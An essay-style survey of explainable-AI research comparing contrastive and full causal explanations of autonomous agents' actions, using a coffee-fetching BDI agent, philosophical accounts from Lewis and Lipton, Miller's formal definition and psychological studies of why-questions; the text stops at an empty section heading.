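# Contrastive and Full Causal Explanations of Autonomous Agents' Behaviour

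## What are a full causal account and a contrastive explanation of an agent's action?

An autonomous agent is a program, or a robot that a program controls, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. When it does something unexpected, people want to know why, and there are two ways to tell them. A full causal account lists everything that led to the action. A contrastive explanation says only why the agent took that action rather than a particular alternative. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people explain events to one another. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gathered their work for computer scientists, most of whom had relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

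### The coffee agent

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, first published in 2021, describe an academic called Jo who is visiting another university and needs coffee. The machine in the little kitchen is free, but it works only with a staff card and makes something that is merely like coffee. Ann, a colleague, has a pod machine in her office. There is also a shop a few buildings away. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the same errand to a software agent, which has these options:

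| Source | Condition | Steps | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a staff card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad, free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Go to the office, take a pod, get coffee | Good, free |
| Shop | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good, expensive |

Suppose that an agent has money and could get a staff card, that Ann is out, and that the agent goes to the shop. Someone asks, "Why did you go to the shop?" This is a plain why-question, because it includes no alternative. A reasonable answer would be that the agent wanted coffee from the shop, had money, knew that Ann was out, and prefers good coffee to bad. If the question is instead, "Why did you go to the shop rather than to Ann's office?", it is contrastive, and "Ann was out" is a sufficient answer. The trip to the shop is the *fact*,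 which happened, and the trip to Ann's office is the *foil*, the alternative that did not. If the foil were the kitchen, Ann's absence would be irrelevant, and the agent would do better to mention the quality of the coffee.

A questioner may also leave the foil unsaid. Someone who asks "Why did you go all the way to the shop?" presumably has a nearer machine in mind, so the question is implicitly contrastive.

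The coffee agent is a *BDI agent*, which acts on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It believes that Ann is out and desires coffee, and its intention is the plan it has adopted, which is to go to the shop. An agent's beliefs may be partial or wrong, as *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) points out. If Ann had returned to her office unnoticed, the agent's belief that she was out would be false but would still explain why it acted.

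The preference for good coffee over bad is a *valuing*. Winikoff and colleagues take the term from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explaining their own behaviour cite likes and dislikes as well as beliefs and desires. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* counts preferences and values among an agent's desires, but separating valuings from desires helps explain choices. All three sources would satisfy the desire for coffee equally well, so a valuing is needed to explain why the agent passed over one that was available.

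A *goal-plan tree* shows all this as a diagram. "Get coffee" is at the top, the three sources branch off below it, each with its condition, and the actions are at the ends of the branches. Some steps branch again; for example, when the agent needs a staff card, it can use its own or a colleague's. The tree shows everything the agent could do, and a *trace* records the actions it took, in this case going to the shop, paying and getting coffee.

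*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) uses logs that record an agent's changes of belief and choices of plan as well as its actions. In one example, the log records a household robot arriving at the fridge, losing the belief that there is beer inside, selecting a new plan and ordering beer online. An explanation based on such a log can identify when fetching a beer stopped being possible.

### Three things that writers call "full"

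The word "full" (or "complete") causes more confusion in this literature than one might expect. In its most demanding sense, it means the whole causal history of an event. The philosopher David Lewis illustrates this with a car crash in *Causal Explanation* (1986). The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner all helped to cause the crash. But each of these had its own causes, and the history also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Between any two links in this history, there are further links. Lewis thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know a whole causal history, let alone convey it.

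The coffee agent's trip also has a causal history of this sort, which goes back through the agent's programmer and the founding of the shop. No system supplies the whole history. It does not even have a definite number of causes, because there is no single right way to divide it. On Lewis's account, the baldness of the tyre can be counted as one cause or as two, the baldness of its inner half and the baldness of its outer half.

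People who build goal-driven agents use a much more modest definition, in which a full account gives every factor that led to the action according to their model of the agent. Winikoff works out these factors from the goal-plan tree and the trace, and each is a belief, a desire or a valuing. An explanation's length is then easy to measure by counting its factors. For one question about the staff card, the full account has six and the contrastive answer has two.

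Such an account is full only relative to a model whose designers have already decided what to leave out. Winikoff, for example, omits "I want coffee" wherever the more specific "I want coffee from the shop" is available. The 2021 method could also produce forward-looking factors ("I need to be in the kitchen in order to get coffee") and factors about failure ("I tried to get pod coffee and could not"), but the 2026 definition includes neither type. The same trip to the shop could therefore have a longer "full" explanation under the 2021 method than under the 2026 definition, even though the agent is the same.

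*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) gives a similar definition for agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward set by their designer. A complete explanation covers every step in a causal chain from the action to the reward. It still includes every factor in the model, but the factors are now things the action leads to. The paper also defines a "minimally complete" explanation, which keeps only the first and last links of the chain and uses no foil. An explanation can therefore be shorter than a full one without being contrastive, so when a study credits a benefit to contrast, brevity may explain it equally well.

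The remaining use of the word has to do with an agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its action in every state. A policy for the coffee errand might begin: if Ann is in, go to her office; if she is out and there is money, go to the shop; otherwise go to the kitchen. It would have to continue until it covered every situation the agent could be in, including halfway down the corridor with a pod in hand. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, call an explanation complete if it describes the agent's behaviour in every state without reference to any other policy. If π(S) is the action that the agent takes in state S, and π′ is a second policy that the listener already knows, their definitions come to this:

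- complete explanation: for every state S, give π(S);
- contrastive explanation: give π(S) where it differs from π′(S), and "same as the contrast" everywhere else.

In their experiment, the agent moved through a maze on a 20-by-20 grid. The known policy belonged to a character called Alice, who goes up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stays put when something blocks her way. Participants saw the agent's policy as a decision tree, a branching series of true-or-false tests. Every branch of the complete version ended in an action, while some branches of the contrastive version ended in "same as Alice".

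Both trees show only what the agent will do, whereas the answers about Ann and the money explain why it did something. Narayanan and colleagues also use "complete" in the causal sense when they review earlier work, describing a complete explanation as one that lists all the causes of an event, but their participants never saw such a list. Results from this experiment and from Winikoff's may therefore both compare "contrastive" with "full" or "complete" explanations but concern quite different texts.

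### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

"If Ann had been in, I would have gone to her office" is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have happened under a different condition. "I went to the shop rather than the office because Ann was out" is a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for one outcome rather than another. Miller makes the same distinction: a foil is an alternative to the event, while a counterfactual, in the sense relevant to causation, is a hypothetical case in which one of the event's causes did not occur. Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, which are about why the agent did something, from counterfactual questions, which are hypotheticals about something it did not do.

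The two often go together, but the coffee agent shows that they are not equivalent. "If I had had no money, I would have gone to the kitchen" is a true counterfactual about the trip to the shop, but it doesn't explain why the agent went to the shop rather than to Ann's office.

There can also be a contrastive answer without the matching counterfactual. Winikoff and colleagues let the preference between office and shop depend on circumstances such as distance and how much money the agent has. An agent that starts out right beside the shop might choose it even with Ann at her desk. On a day when Ann happens to be out, the method still cites her absence, because her absence did rule out the office. The counterfactual "if Ann had been in, I would have gone there" would nevertheless be false. A listener who hears the first statement and infers the second has learned something wrong about the agent.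 (Philosophers have a stricter test for contrastive answers, Peter Lipton's difference condition, quoted in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which asks for a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's absence.)

The literature does not reliably distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) and *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) both complain that people often conflate the two. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) still does so, defining a contrastive explanation as the smallest change to a case that would alter a model's decision about it, which is the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation. Its method finds the most similar training example with a different label and presents it as the explanation. This may well be useful to someone who wants a different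 decision next time. But it is a different kind of explanation from "Ann was out", so evidence that people like one is not automatically evidence about the other.

### Who needs which answer

According to Winikoff and colleagues, explanations help users anticipate a system, coordinate with it and understand its limits. The contrastive answer is probably enough for a user who is puzzled by one trip to the shop. A user who plans to send the agent for coffee every day might get more from the longer answer, which also includes the condition that the shop is an option only when there is money.

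Davies and Esfandiari note that a developer may be satisfied with a low-level trace or the identifier of a plan, neither of which would mean much to an end user. Yan, Burattini and colleagues, in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, also treat explanation as a matter for engineers as well as users. Debugging is partly contrastive, since a programmer looking for a fault usually expected the program to do something else. Dennis and Oren (2021) build on this in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*. In their system, a person and an agent gradually reveal to each other what each takes to be the relevant beliefs, plans and events, until they find where their versions diverge or conclude that they agree.

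An explanation's omissions matter more to an investigator, because an omitted cause may be the one somebody is responsible for. Lewis observes that people who name different causes of a crash may agree about its history, since one may be looking for the most blameworthy part and another for the part that is easiest to remedy. A single contrast will not give both of them the cause they are looking for. However, Winikoff cites some contrary evidence, a 2021 experiment on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. People who received contrastive explanations were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people who received answers to plain why-questions. The two groups did not differ significantly in their understanding of the vehicle.

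Winikoff sets out the general argument for contrastive explanations before testing it on human participants. Because they are shorter, they should put less *cognitive load* on the listener, that is, make smaller demands on working memory. People should therefore prefer them and also benefit more from them. Miller holds a similar view, arguing that the cognitive burden of complete explanations is too great. He adds that people seem to be built to process contrasts, and would find a contrastive explanation more intuitive even where the full one was manageable.

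Each step of this could fail separately. Contrastive explanations need not be shorter in every sense, and Narayanan and colleagues deliberately included policies for which the contrastive tree was larger. They also point out that the reader has to keep the contrast in mind, which is a burden not measured by counting words or factors. Their participants had to memorise Alice's rule before they could use "same as Alice". The last step contains separate claims about what people prefer and what serves them well, since, as Winikoff notes, people may prefer explanations that serve them less well.

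## What does "rather than" add to a why-question?

Nobody can recite the whole causal history of an event, so every answer to a why-question leaves something out. A questioner can add "rather than" to indicate what to leave out. Lewis takes roughly this view. His main thesis is that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. It is enough to name one cause, trace a chain of them, or describe the general kind of process at work. A denial can also explain an event. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, the answer "just coincidence" gives information about the causal history because it rules out a plot.

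Lewis holds that every question has a complete true answer. Some complete answers are easy to give, but the answer to a why-question never is, so questioners have to settle for part of it and need ways to indicate which part they want. One way is to name an alternative using "rather than". For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. Lewis's rule is to leave out anything that would also have been part of the alternative's history if the alternative had happened.

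Lewis did not think this called for a special theory. An explanation can tell listeners what they already know, give them more than they can handle, or be about the wrong thing, but so can information on any other subject, such as Melbourne's trams. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reaches a similar position using formal models of conversation. Its main claim is that several hallmarks of explanation emerge from how conversation works and the minimal assumption that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence. Earlier formal accounts had built some of these hallmarks into their definitions.

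### One fact, several foils

*Contrastive Explanation* recounts the best-known example in this literature, from Alan Garfinkel (1981), in which a journalist asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks and Sutton jokes, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wants to know why he robs at all. Garfinkel concluded that we always explain a state of affairs together with a definite set of alternatives.

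At about the same time, Bas van Fraassen gave why-questions a three-part structure: a *topic* P, which is the fact; a *contrast class* X, which contains P and its alternatives; and a relation R, which determines whether something is relevant enough to P to count as an answer. Anyone who asks the question presupposes that P is true and that everything else in X is false. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A must be true and stand in the relation R to the topic. Sutton and the journalist have the same topic in mind but different contrast classes.

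In *Making a Difference*, Lipton takes an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. An Indian peasant explains a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock reserves of food. Both are right about the causes, but the peasant is comparing this year with other years, and the official is comparing India with other countries. If India never has adequate reserves, the lack of them cannot explain why the famine came this year rather than last year. And if other countries had the same drought but no famine, the drought cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than them. The fact being explained is the same famine, but each cause explains it relative to only one of the two foils.

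People often leave the foil unstated. Someone who asks why a barn caught fire will usually accept the answer that somebody dropped a lit cigarette in the hay, although the fire also needed oxygen and dry hay. Germund Hesslow, whose account *Contrastive Explanation* also reports, argues that this is because we compare the barn with ordinary barns. He proposes two tests for a good answer. The other barns would have burned too if the same cause had been present in them, and this barn would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails the first test because the other barns contain it and have not burned.

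Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, describe two sources of foils: surprise and a wish to change things. In 2006, 61% of Belgians between 15 and 64 were in work. Someone who expected the European average might ask why the figure was not 64.4%, and a good answer identifies a cause that they had overlooked. Someone who wants to change things might ask why it was not 70%, the European target, or why the Netherlands reached 74.3%. The answer then has to be something that people can alter. Weber and Van Bouwel imagine two neighbouring cities that always had cholera after heavy rain, until one of them built sewers. When the other city has its next outbreak, rain is a cause, but the lack of sewers is the useful answer.

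### Does "P rather than Q" just mean "P and not Q"?

In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary why-question about the conjunction "P and not Q", since anyone who asks it takes for granted that P is true and Q is not. If he is right, "rather than" doesn't narrow down what has to be explained. A contrastive explanation would, if anything, be longer than a plain one, because it would have to cover two facts.

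Lipton argues against a version of this view that he calls the exclusion model, in which one explains why P happened and then notes that P ruled out Q. His main counterexample is paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. We can explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis by saying that only Smith had untreated syphilis. But both men could have had paresis, so the model's requirement that P rule out Q is not met.

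The exclusion model also fails when fact and foil do exclude each other. Suppose that Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs particularly well. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who doesn't share this strength, but not why he beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Yet Johnson's victory ruled out a victory by either of them, so on the exclusion model any explanation of the victory should explain equally well why he beat each of them.

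Lipton raised a related problem for Temple's conjunction in an earlier paper. To explain "P and not Q", one has to explain both P and not-Q. For the barn, this would mean giving a complete account of why it burned, including the oxygen, and then an account of why barns do not normally burn, but hardly anyone who asks the question wants all of this.

Temple has a point about the grammar, because the question presupposes both halves of the conjunction. Lipton also restates the contrastive question without "rather than", as a request for a certain type of explanation of P, *given* that either P or Q was going to happen. Both sides therefore think the question can be rephrased, but they disagree about whether the foil still limits the answer once it is. Lipton seems to be right that it does, since otherwise the altitude would explain Johnson's win over Williams.

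In 2021, *Contrastive Explanation* objected that few researchers in explainable AI use the difference between fact and foil, and that many instead give two full explanations, one of each. This is more or less the approach that follows from Temple's reading, and it leaves the listener to find the difference.

### Lipton's difference condition

Lewis's rule avoids these problems, but Lipton thinks it allows too many answers. Suppose that Oxford had also invited Lewis in 1979. The invitation from Monash was a cause of his going to Melbourne and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so the rule allows it as an answer. But it does not explain why he chose Melbourne when he had both invitations. In the same way, Smith's syphilis would never have caused paresis in Jones, so the rule allows it as an answer even if Jones had syphilis too.

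Repairing the rule by applying it to types of cause would make it too strict. The rule would then exclude an invitation if *any* invitation would have helped to bring Lewis to Oxford. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the repaired rule would reject "Monash invited me" even when no other university had invited him.

Lipton's alternative compares two histories that both really happened. His *difference condition* is that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The last phrase is awkward, but it means only whatever actually went on in the case where the foil failed to occur, such as Jones's medical history. The two rules look like this side by side:

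- Lewis: c was a cause of P, and c would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened.
- Lipton: c was a cause of P, and nothing corresponding to c happened in the actual history of not-Q.

Lipton's condition resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which, like a controlled experiment, looks for the cause of an effect by comparing a case that has the effect with a similar case that lacks it. Both look for an earlier difference between the cases, though Mill was inferring causes and Lipton is using them to explain. The coffee agent's "Ann was out" also fits Lipton's condition if we treat the conditions attached to the two options as corresponding. The condition for going to the shop held, and the one for going to Ann's office did not.

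Lipton admits that this proviso is a weakness and calls his model clearly too simple as it stands. It does not define "corresponding", so it does not specify which absences are relevant. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he chose Melbourne over Oxford. The model also works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there was only one thermometer and one change of temperature, so there is no second history from which something is missing. Real cases also usually differ in several ways, some of which may have opposing effects.

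### Why the narrower question can be easier

One reason, implicit in the difference condition, is that a person can sometimes identify a difference between two cases without knowing everything that led to either of them. Lipton also has a less obvious reason, about what people are asking when they pose a plain why-question.

When we ask why something happened, he suggests, we often want to know how the past would have been different if it had not happened. We can easily say that Johnson would not have won if he had never trained, but it is much harder to say what would have been different beforehand if he had not won, because there are so many ways to lose a race. A foil focusses the question. If we stipulate that Christie won instead, there is much less to consider.

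A foil can also hold part of the past constant. India might have avoided famine if it had rained or if the government had stored food. If we compare India with other countries that had the same drought, we hold the drought constant, so the answer has to be about something else. Choosing Jones as the foil for Smith likewise holds constant everything their histories share, including similarities we don't know about.

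The shared background also makes it easier to give an answer that feels complete. An older ideal, the deductive-nomological model, requires an explanation to consist of laws and particular facts from which one can deduce the event. Lipton implies that this isn't feasible for Lewis's trip to Monash. A contrastive answer gives what he calls "sufficiency on the cheap". It identifies something that was enough to make the difference, given everything the two cases have in common.

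Lipton thinks a contrastive answer can be better even when the full one is available. He imagines that his car is belching black smoke and God gives him a complete deductive explanation. Many of the causes in it are also causes of the car running normally, and removing one of those might wreck the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* would be much more useful for repairing it.

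A contrastive answer can still require information that a full explanation leaves out. A deductive explanation of why the mercury rose usually assumes that the glass did not break. It can therefore explain why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. The same could happen with an agent whose explanation is full only relative to its designers' model. If the designers left out the factor that separates the fact from a particular foil, the full explanation will not contain it.

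### Plain questions with no hidden foil

Many philosophers now think that all explanation is contrastive, and that a why-question with no stated foil has an implicit one. Khalifa, a self-described contrastivist, notes that both van Fraassen and Lipton accept this view, even though they disagree about whether we should infer that the best explanation of the evidence is true. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* makes the weaker claim that people typically understand "Why did this happen?" relative to a set of relevant alternatives, which often depends on the interests of the person asking.

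Weber and Van Bouwel treat plain why-questions as separate from contrastive ones. If John has stolen a bicycle, we can ask why he stole a bicycle rather than something else, or why he stole something rather than nothing. We can also just ask why he stole a bicycle, and they point out that most classical theories of explanation were about questions like this.

A why-question without a foil cannot be answered by citing a difference. The natural answer is an unbroken causal chain leading up to the event. Weber and Van Bouwel take a distinction from the philosopher Ned Hall, between producing an event and being something the event depends on, that helps show why somemight want such a chain. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, competing to smash it, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Every stage of its flight is a cause of the smash, because it belongs to the process that produces it. But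 the smash does not depend on her throw, since without it Billy's rock would break the bottle a moment later. Her throw therefore makes no difference to whether the bottle ends up broken, yet following her rock from her hand to the glass is still a good answer to why the bottle broke.

Gijsbers (2018) accepts that non-contrastive why-questions exist but thinks they are very rare. In his view, a plain why-question is implicitly contrastive unless the person asking wants to know everything that made a difference to the fact. A non-contrastive explanation would then be a full explanation, which nobody can give, and all the explanations people actually give are partial. This seems right for events like a car crash, whose causal chains have no smallest links, but less clearly right for a program. The trace of a BDI agent can record each change of belief and choice of plan, so there is a definite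 chain from the goal to the action, and an engineer could reasonably ask to see all of it.

### Miller's definition

The phrase "a corresponding event" is too imprecise for a computer to use. Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* makes the difference condition more exact by restating it in terms of structural causal models, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used to define causes.

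A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model. Each of the others has an equation that computes its value from the rest. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and works everything out again. In this framework, one or more variables having particular values, written X = x, are an *actual cause* of an event if:

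1. X = x is true and the event happened.
2. With different values for X, the event would not have happened, at least if certain other variables keep the values they actually had.
3. X = x includes nothing superfluous.

The qualification in the second condition deals with cases like Suzy's. If we delete only her throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit anything. If we hold that fact fixed and delete Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

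Miller then defines a *contrastive cause*. It is a pair, X = x and X = y, in which the same variables appear twice with different values. The pair is a contrastive cause of P rather than Q if it meets five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q is false in the actual situation.
3. There is some hypothetical situation, which one reaches by setting one or more variables by hand, in which X = y is at least part of a cause of Q.
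4. The two halves have nothing in common. This is the difference condition.
5. X is as large as it can be without breaking any of the other conditions, so that the answer does not omit a relevant difference.

The cause has to be a pair because it explains a difference between the fact and the foil. The first value is actual, since it helped to bring about the fact, while the second is hypothetical, since the foil never happened and so nothing actually caused it. Using the same variable for both values also settles which events correspond, a question Lipton left open. For example, "the temperature was rising" corresponds to "the temperature was falling" simply because these are two values of one variable. The drawback is that correspondence now depends on which variables the modeller chose.

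Miller allows the second half to be hypothetical, which moves him some way back towards Lewis and resolves the thermometer problem. He separately defines *bi-factual* questions ("Why P this time but Q last time?") for cases like Smith and Jones, where both histories are real and the second value comes from the other actual case. Doctors in one study of AI-assisted diagnosis similarly asked for examples of past patients who had presented in the same way but might have had a different diagnosis.

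### A bee and a fly

Miller's main example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of small creatures by five features:

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Any other combination gives "Unknown". The model describes the program, not nature, so having six legs helps cause the output "Bee" but does not make an animal a bee.

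Suppose that the output is "Bee". Each of the five features is an actual cause, because if any one of them had been different, the output would have been something else. A full account would therefore list all five. Now suppose someone asks why the program answered "Bee" rather than "Fly". Six legs are a cause of "Bee", but they would also be a cause of "Fly", so both halves of the pair would have the same value, and the fourth condition rules out the legs. It rules out the five eyes and the compound eyes for the same reason. Two pairs remain: a stinger rather than no stinger, and four wings rather than two.

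Miller also uses the example to argue against Temple. Suppose we know only that the creature has four wings. We don't know the other four of the five causes of the output "Bee", so we cannot explain "Bee and not Fly". But we can explain why it was "Bee" rather than "Fly", because a fly would have had two wings.

The table shows that a contrastive explanation is short only when the fact and the foil have a lot in common. With "Beetle" as the foil, the answer also has to include the number of eyes, since beetles have two, which brings the total to three pairs. With "Spider", all five features differ, so the contrastive answer includes every cause in the full account and a hypothetical value for each one.

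Changing the feature in only one pair may not produce the foil. A creature with two wings and a stinger is not in the table, so changing only the wings would produce "Unknown". Miller proves that switching all the contrastive causes to their second values does produce the foil. He also proves a version of Lipton's "given P or Q". If we assume that the output had to be "Bee" or "Fly", the ordinary causes of "Bee" are exactly the features in the contrastive pairs.

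The third condition also implies that the foil must be possible. Suppose someone asks why the program did not answer "Butterfly". The program does not have that output, so no set of features causes it in any situation. The second half of the pair can therefore never exist, and there is no difference to report. Miller thinks this is correct, and that the right response is to say that the foil is impossible. Real agents need some such response, since users may not know what an agent is unable to do.

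### What the listener already knows

In Miller's account, a cause counts as an explanation only if the listener did not already know it. He represents the listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener still considers possible. The listener must already accept that P happened and Q did not, and must be unsure whether what the explanation says is true. The explanation should also contain nothing unnecessary.

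This can have odd results. A planning program might perform one action to make another possible, such as unlocking a door before going through it. If a listener asks why it did the first action rather than the second, the obvious answer is that the second was not yet possible. But a listener who knows the program's rules and goals could have worked this out, so on Miller's definition there is no explanation to give. The same is true of the bee, because anyone who knows the whole table can infer the stinger from the output.

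Miller defends this result by arguing that such a listener does not need an explanation. He also has a more general definition for listeners who do not know all the rules, in which the explanation can include a missing rule. For example, the program could explain that the second action has a precondition to somebody who did not know this. Most users of an agent probably do not know all the rules.

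### The 2023 modifications

Miller based his definition of a contrastive explanation on Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of a non-contrastive one, which Halpern has since replaced. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows that relying on the older definition causes problems.

Either lightning or a dropped match could start a forest fire. One would expect each to be a possible explanation for a listener who doesn't know which of these happened, or whether there was a fire at all. Under the 2005 definition there is no explanation for this listener, because the listener must already be certain that the fire occurred.

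In a second version of the story, a match starts a fire only if someone has also spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine too. The sensible explanation of the fire is the lightning. But the 2005 definition requires an explanation to contain something the listener does not know, so it adds irrelevant details, as in "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match". Miller's contrastive version does even worse, because when the question is why there was a fire rather than no fire, it returns four answers, including that nobody dropped a match, and none of them mentions lightning.

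McAreavey and Liu propose two replacements. The first uses Halpern's newer definition, in which an explanation needs to contain only part of an actual cause, but must be enough to bring about the event in every situation the listener considers possible. The listener no longer has to be sure of the event in advance. Under this definition, "lightning rather than no lightning" becomes an answer, and the absence of a match no longer appears in the answers.

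Their second replacement follows the philosopher Jan Borner, who also found a fault in the newer definition. Under that definition, the match alone counts as an explanation in the benzine story, since the listener could deduce that there was benzine. Borner objects that people do not automatically deduce everything that follows from what they know, so such explanations leave them with a riddle to solve. In his version, an explanation may omit only what the listener is already certain of, so the plain explanation has to mention both the match and the benzine. The contrastive explanation likewise has one pair for the match and one for the benzine.

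McAreavey and Liu also show that Miller's definition and both replacements follow the same method, which can start from any definition of a plain explanation. The method takes part of an explanation of the fact and part of an explanation of the foil in some hypothetical situation. It then keeps the variables that appear in both with different values, and as many of them as possible. This works only if the fact and the foil could not both be true in any situation the listener considers possible. Miller assumed this condition but did not include it in his theorem, so McAreavey and Liu add it.

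A contrastive explanation can therefore be no better than the plain definition it is built on, and the fire examples suggest that it can be worse. The recipe also qualifies Lipton's claim that contrastive questions are easier. He was thinking of people, who can notice that Smith had syphilis and Jones did not while knowing little else about either of them. Miller's definition is for an explainer with complete knowledge, which already has the causes of the fact and uses the foil to decide which of them to mention. The contrast gives such an agent more work to do, though it saves the listener some.

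## Do people ask contrastive questions, and what do they accept as an answer?

An agent needs to work out a contrast only if its users want one. Miller thinks they always do. His survey reports as a major finding that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, not simply why it happened. He draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". People who build agents still rely on this idea. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, quote Hilton in support of a program that explains nurses' shift schedules.

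Psychologists have good evidence that people explain an event by comparing it with something else. It is harder to show that a person who asks "why" has one particular alternative in mind, and an agent would need to know that alternative to shorten its answer.

### Looking for what was abnormal

Hart and Honoré, the legal theorists behind the famine example, also considered a train crash. The train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. But if trains regularly run at that speed with that load, people say the bent rail caused the crash. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, turned this into a psychological theory, the abnormal conditions focus model, in which people compare an event with the normal case and call whatever was abnormal "the" cause.

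To test it, they gave people short descriptions of events and information about how often similar things happen. In one description, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda too, Ralph trips over almost all his other partners, and he has almost always tripped over Linda in the past. In another, Sally buys something at a supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there, Sally buys something at almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always bought something at this one.

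The pattern is the same in both cases, and neither event seems to have a cause to find, since it happens whoever is involved. Yet participants said there was something special about Ralph and about Linda, and nothing special about Sally or the supermarket. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that they filled in a missing fact from their own knowledge. Most people buy something on most visits to a supermarket, but people trip over their dancing partners only sometimes, so Ralph and Linda stand out from the normal case and Sally does not. Although nobody had mentioned a comparison to them, the participants were comparing each event with what usually happens, rather than with a specific alternative event.

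Another of Hilton's experiments shows that people can reject an explanation they believe. A watch breaks when a hammer hits it, so the obvious explanation is the hammer blow. Some participants then learned that this was a routine test in a factory. They now found the explanation less informative and less relevant, but no less true. They were probably comparing the watch with others that survive the same blow, so a fault in the glass would be a better explanation. Hilton also described a factory worker with lung cancer. When participants learned that the man smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease, they also became less inclined to believe that the factory was responsible.

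Cheng and Novick (1991) distinguish the appeal to abnormality from two other accounts of results like these. People may instead mention whatever will inform the listener, or whatever varies with the effect across a "focal set", meaning the events that the context makes relevant. All three accounts predict that people won't blame oxygen for the barn fire, because oxygen is normal, already known to the listener, and present in every barn whether or not it burns. The fact that people blame the cigarette therefore doesn't settle which account is right.

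People also don't always think contrastively about causes. Two experiments by McGill and Klein (1993) suggest that it depends on the task. People were more likely to compare the event with background cases and look for what was distinctive about it when nobody had proposed a cause. When they had to evaluate a specific candidate, they might instead consider whether the event would have happened without it. A user who asks an agent "Did you go to the shop because Ann was out?" has already proposed a cause. If the agent would have gone there anyway, a simple "yes" could mislead the user.

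### What a question takes for granted

Hilton treats explanation as a kind of conversation, and so expects it to follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk. Grice had four maxims:

- Quality: say what is true, or at least probably true.
- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

The maxims of quantity and relation make an explanation short. Suppose someone asks the coffee agent why it went to the shop rather than to Ann's office. They evidently know that it went to the shop, and they seem to accept that it wanted coffee and could also have got some at the office. The answer "I wanted coffee" would be true, but it would tell them nothing new and would be irrelevant to the choice between the two places.

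The agent can be wrong about what the questioner knows. For example, a passer-by who saw the agent walk past Ann's door could ask the same question without knowing that coffee was involved.

People seem to adjust their explanations as Grice's maxims imply. In the experiments in *Attribution in conversational context* (1993), whose design Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, a pupil who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Some believed that this person already knew about George, some that the person knew about the circumstances of the fight, and some that the person knew about neither. Participants tended to choose a cause they thought the listener had not heard about. People who habitually monitor the impression they make on others were no better at this, and if anything slightly worse.

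How informative an explanation is also depends on whether the listener knows the goal. Hilton reports a 1984 study in which people thought "John was hungry" was more likely than "John had money in his pocket" to be part of the explanation for why John stopped at a restaurant. In a later experiment, Hilton and a colleague found that people also considered goals like hunger more informative and relevant than preconditions like money. But if participants already knew that John was hungry, the money became more informative. By the same logic, "I had money" is a poor answer for someone who does not know that the coffee agent wants coffee, and a better one for someone who does.

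### Working out an unstated foil

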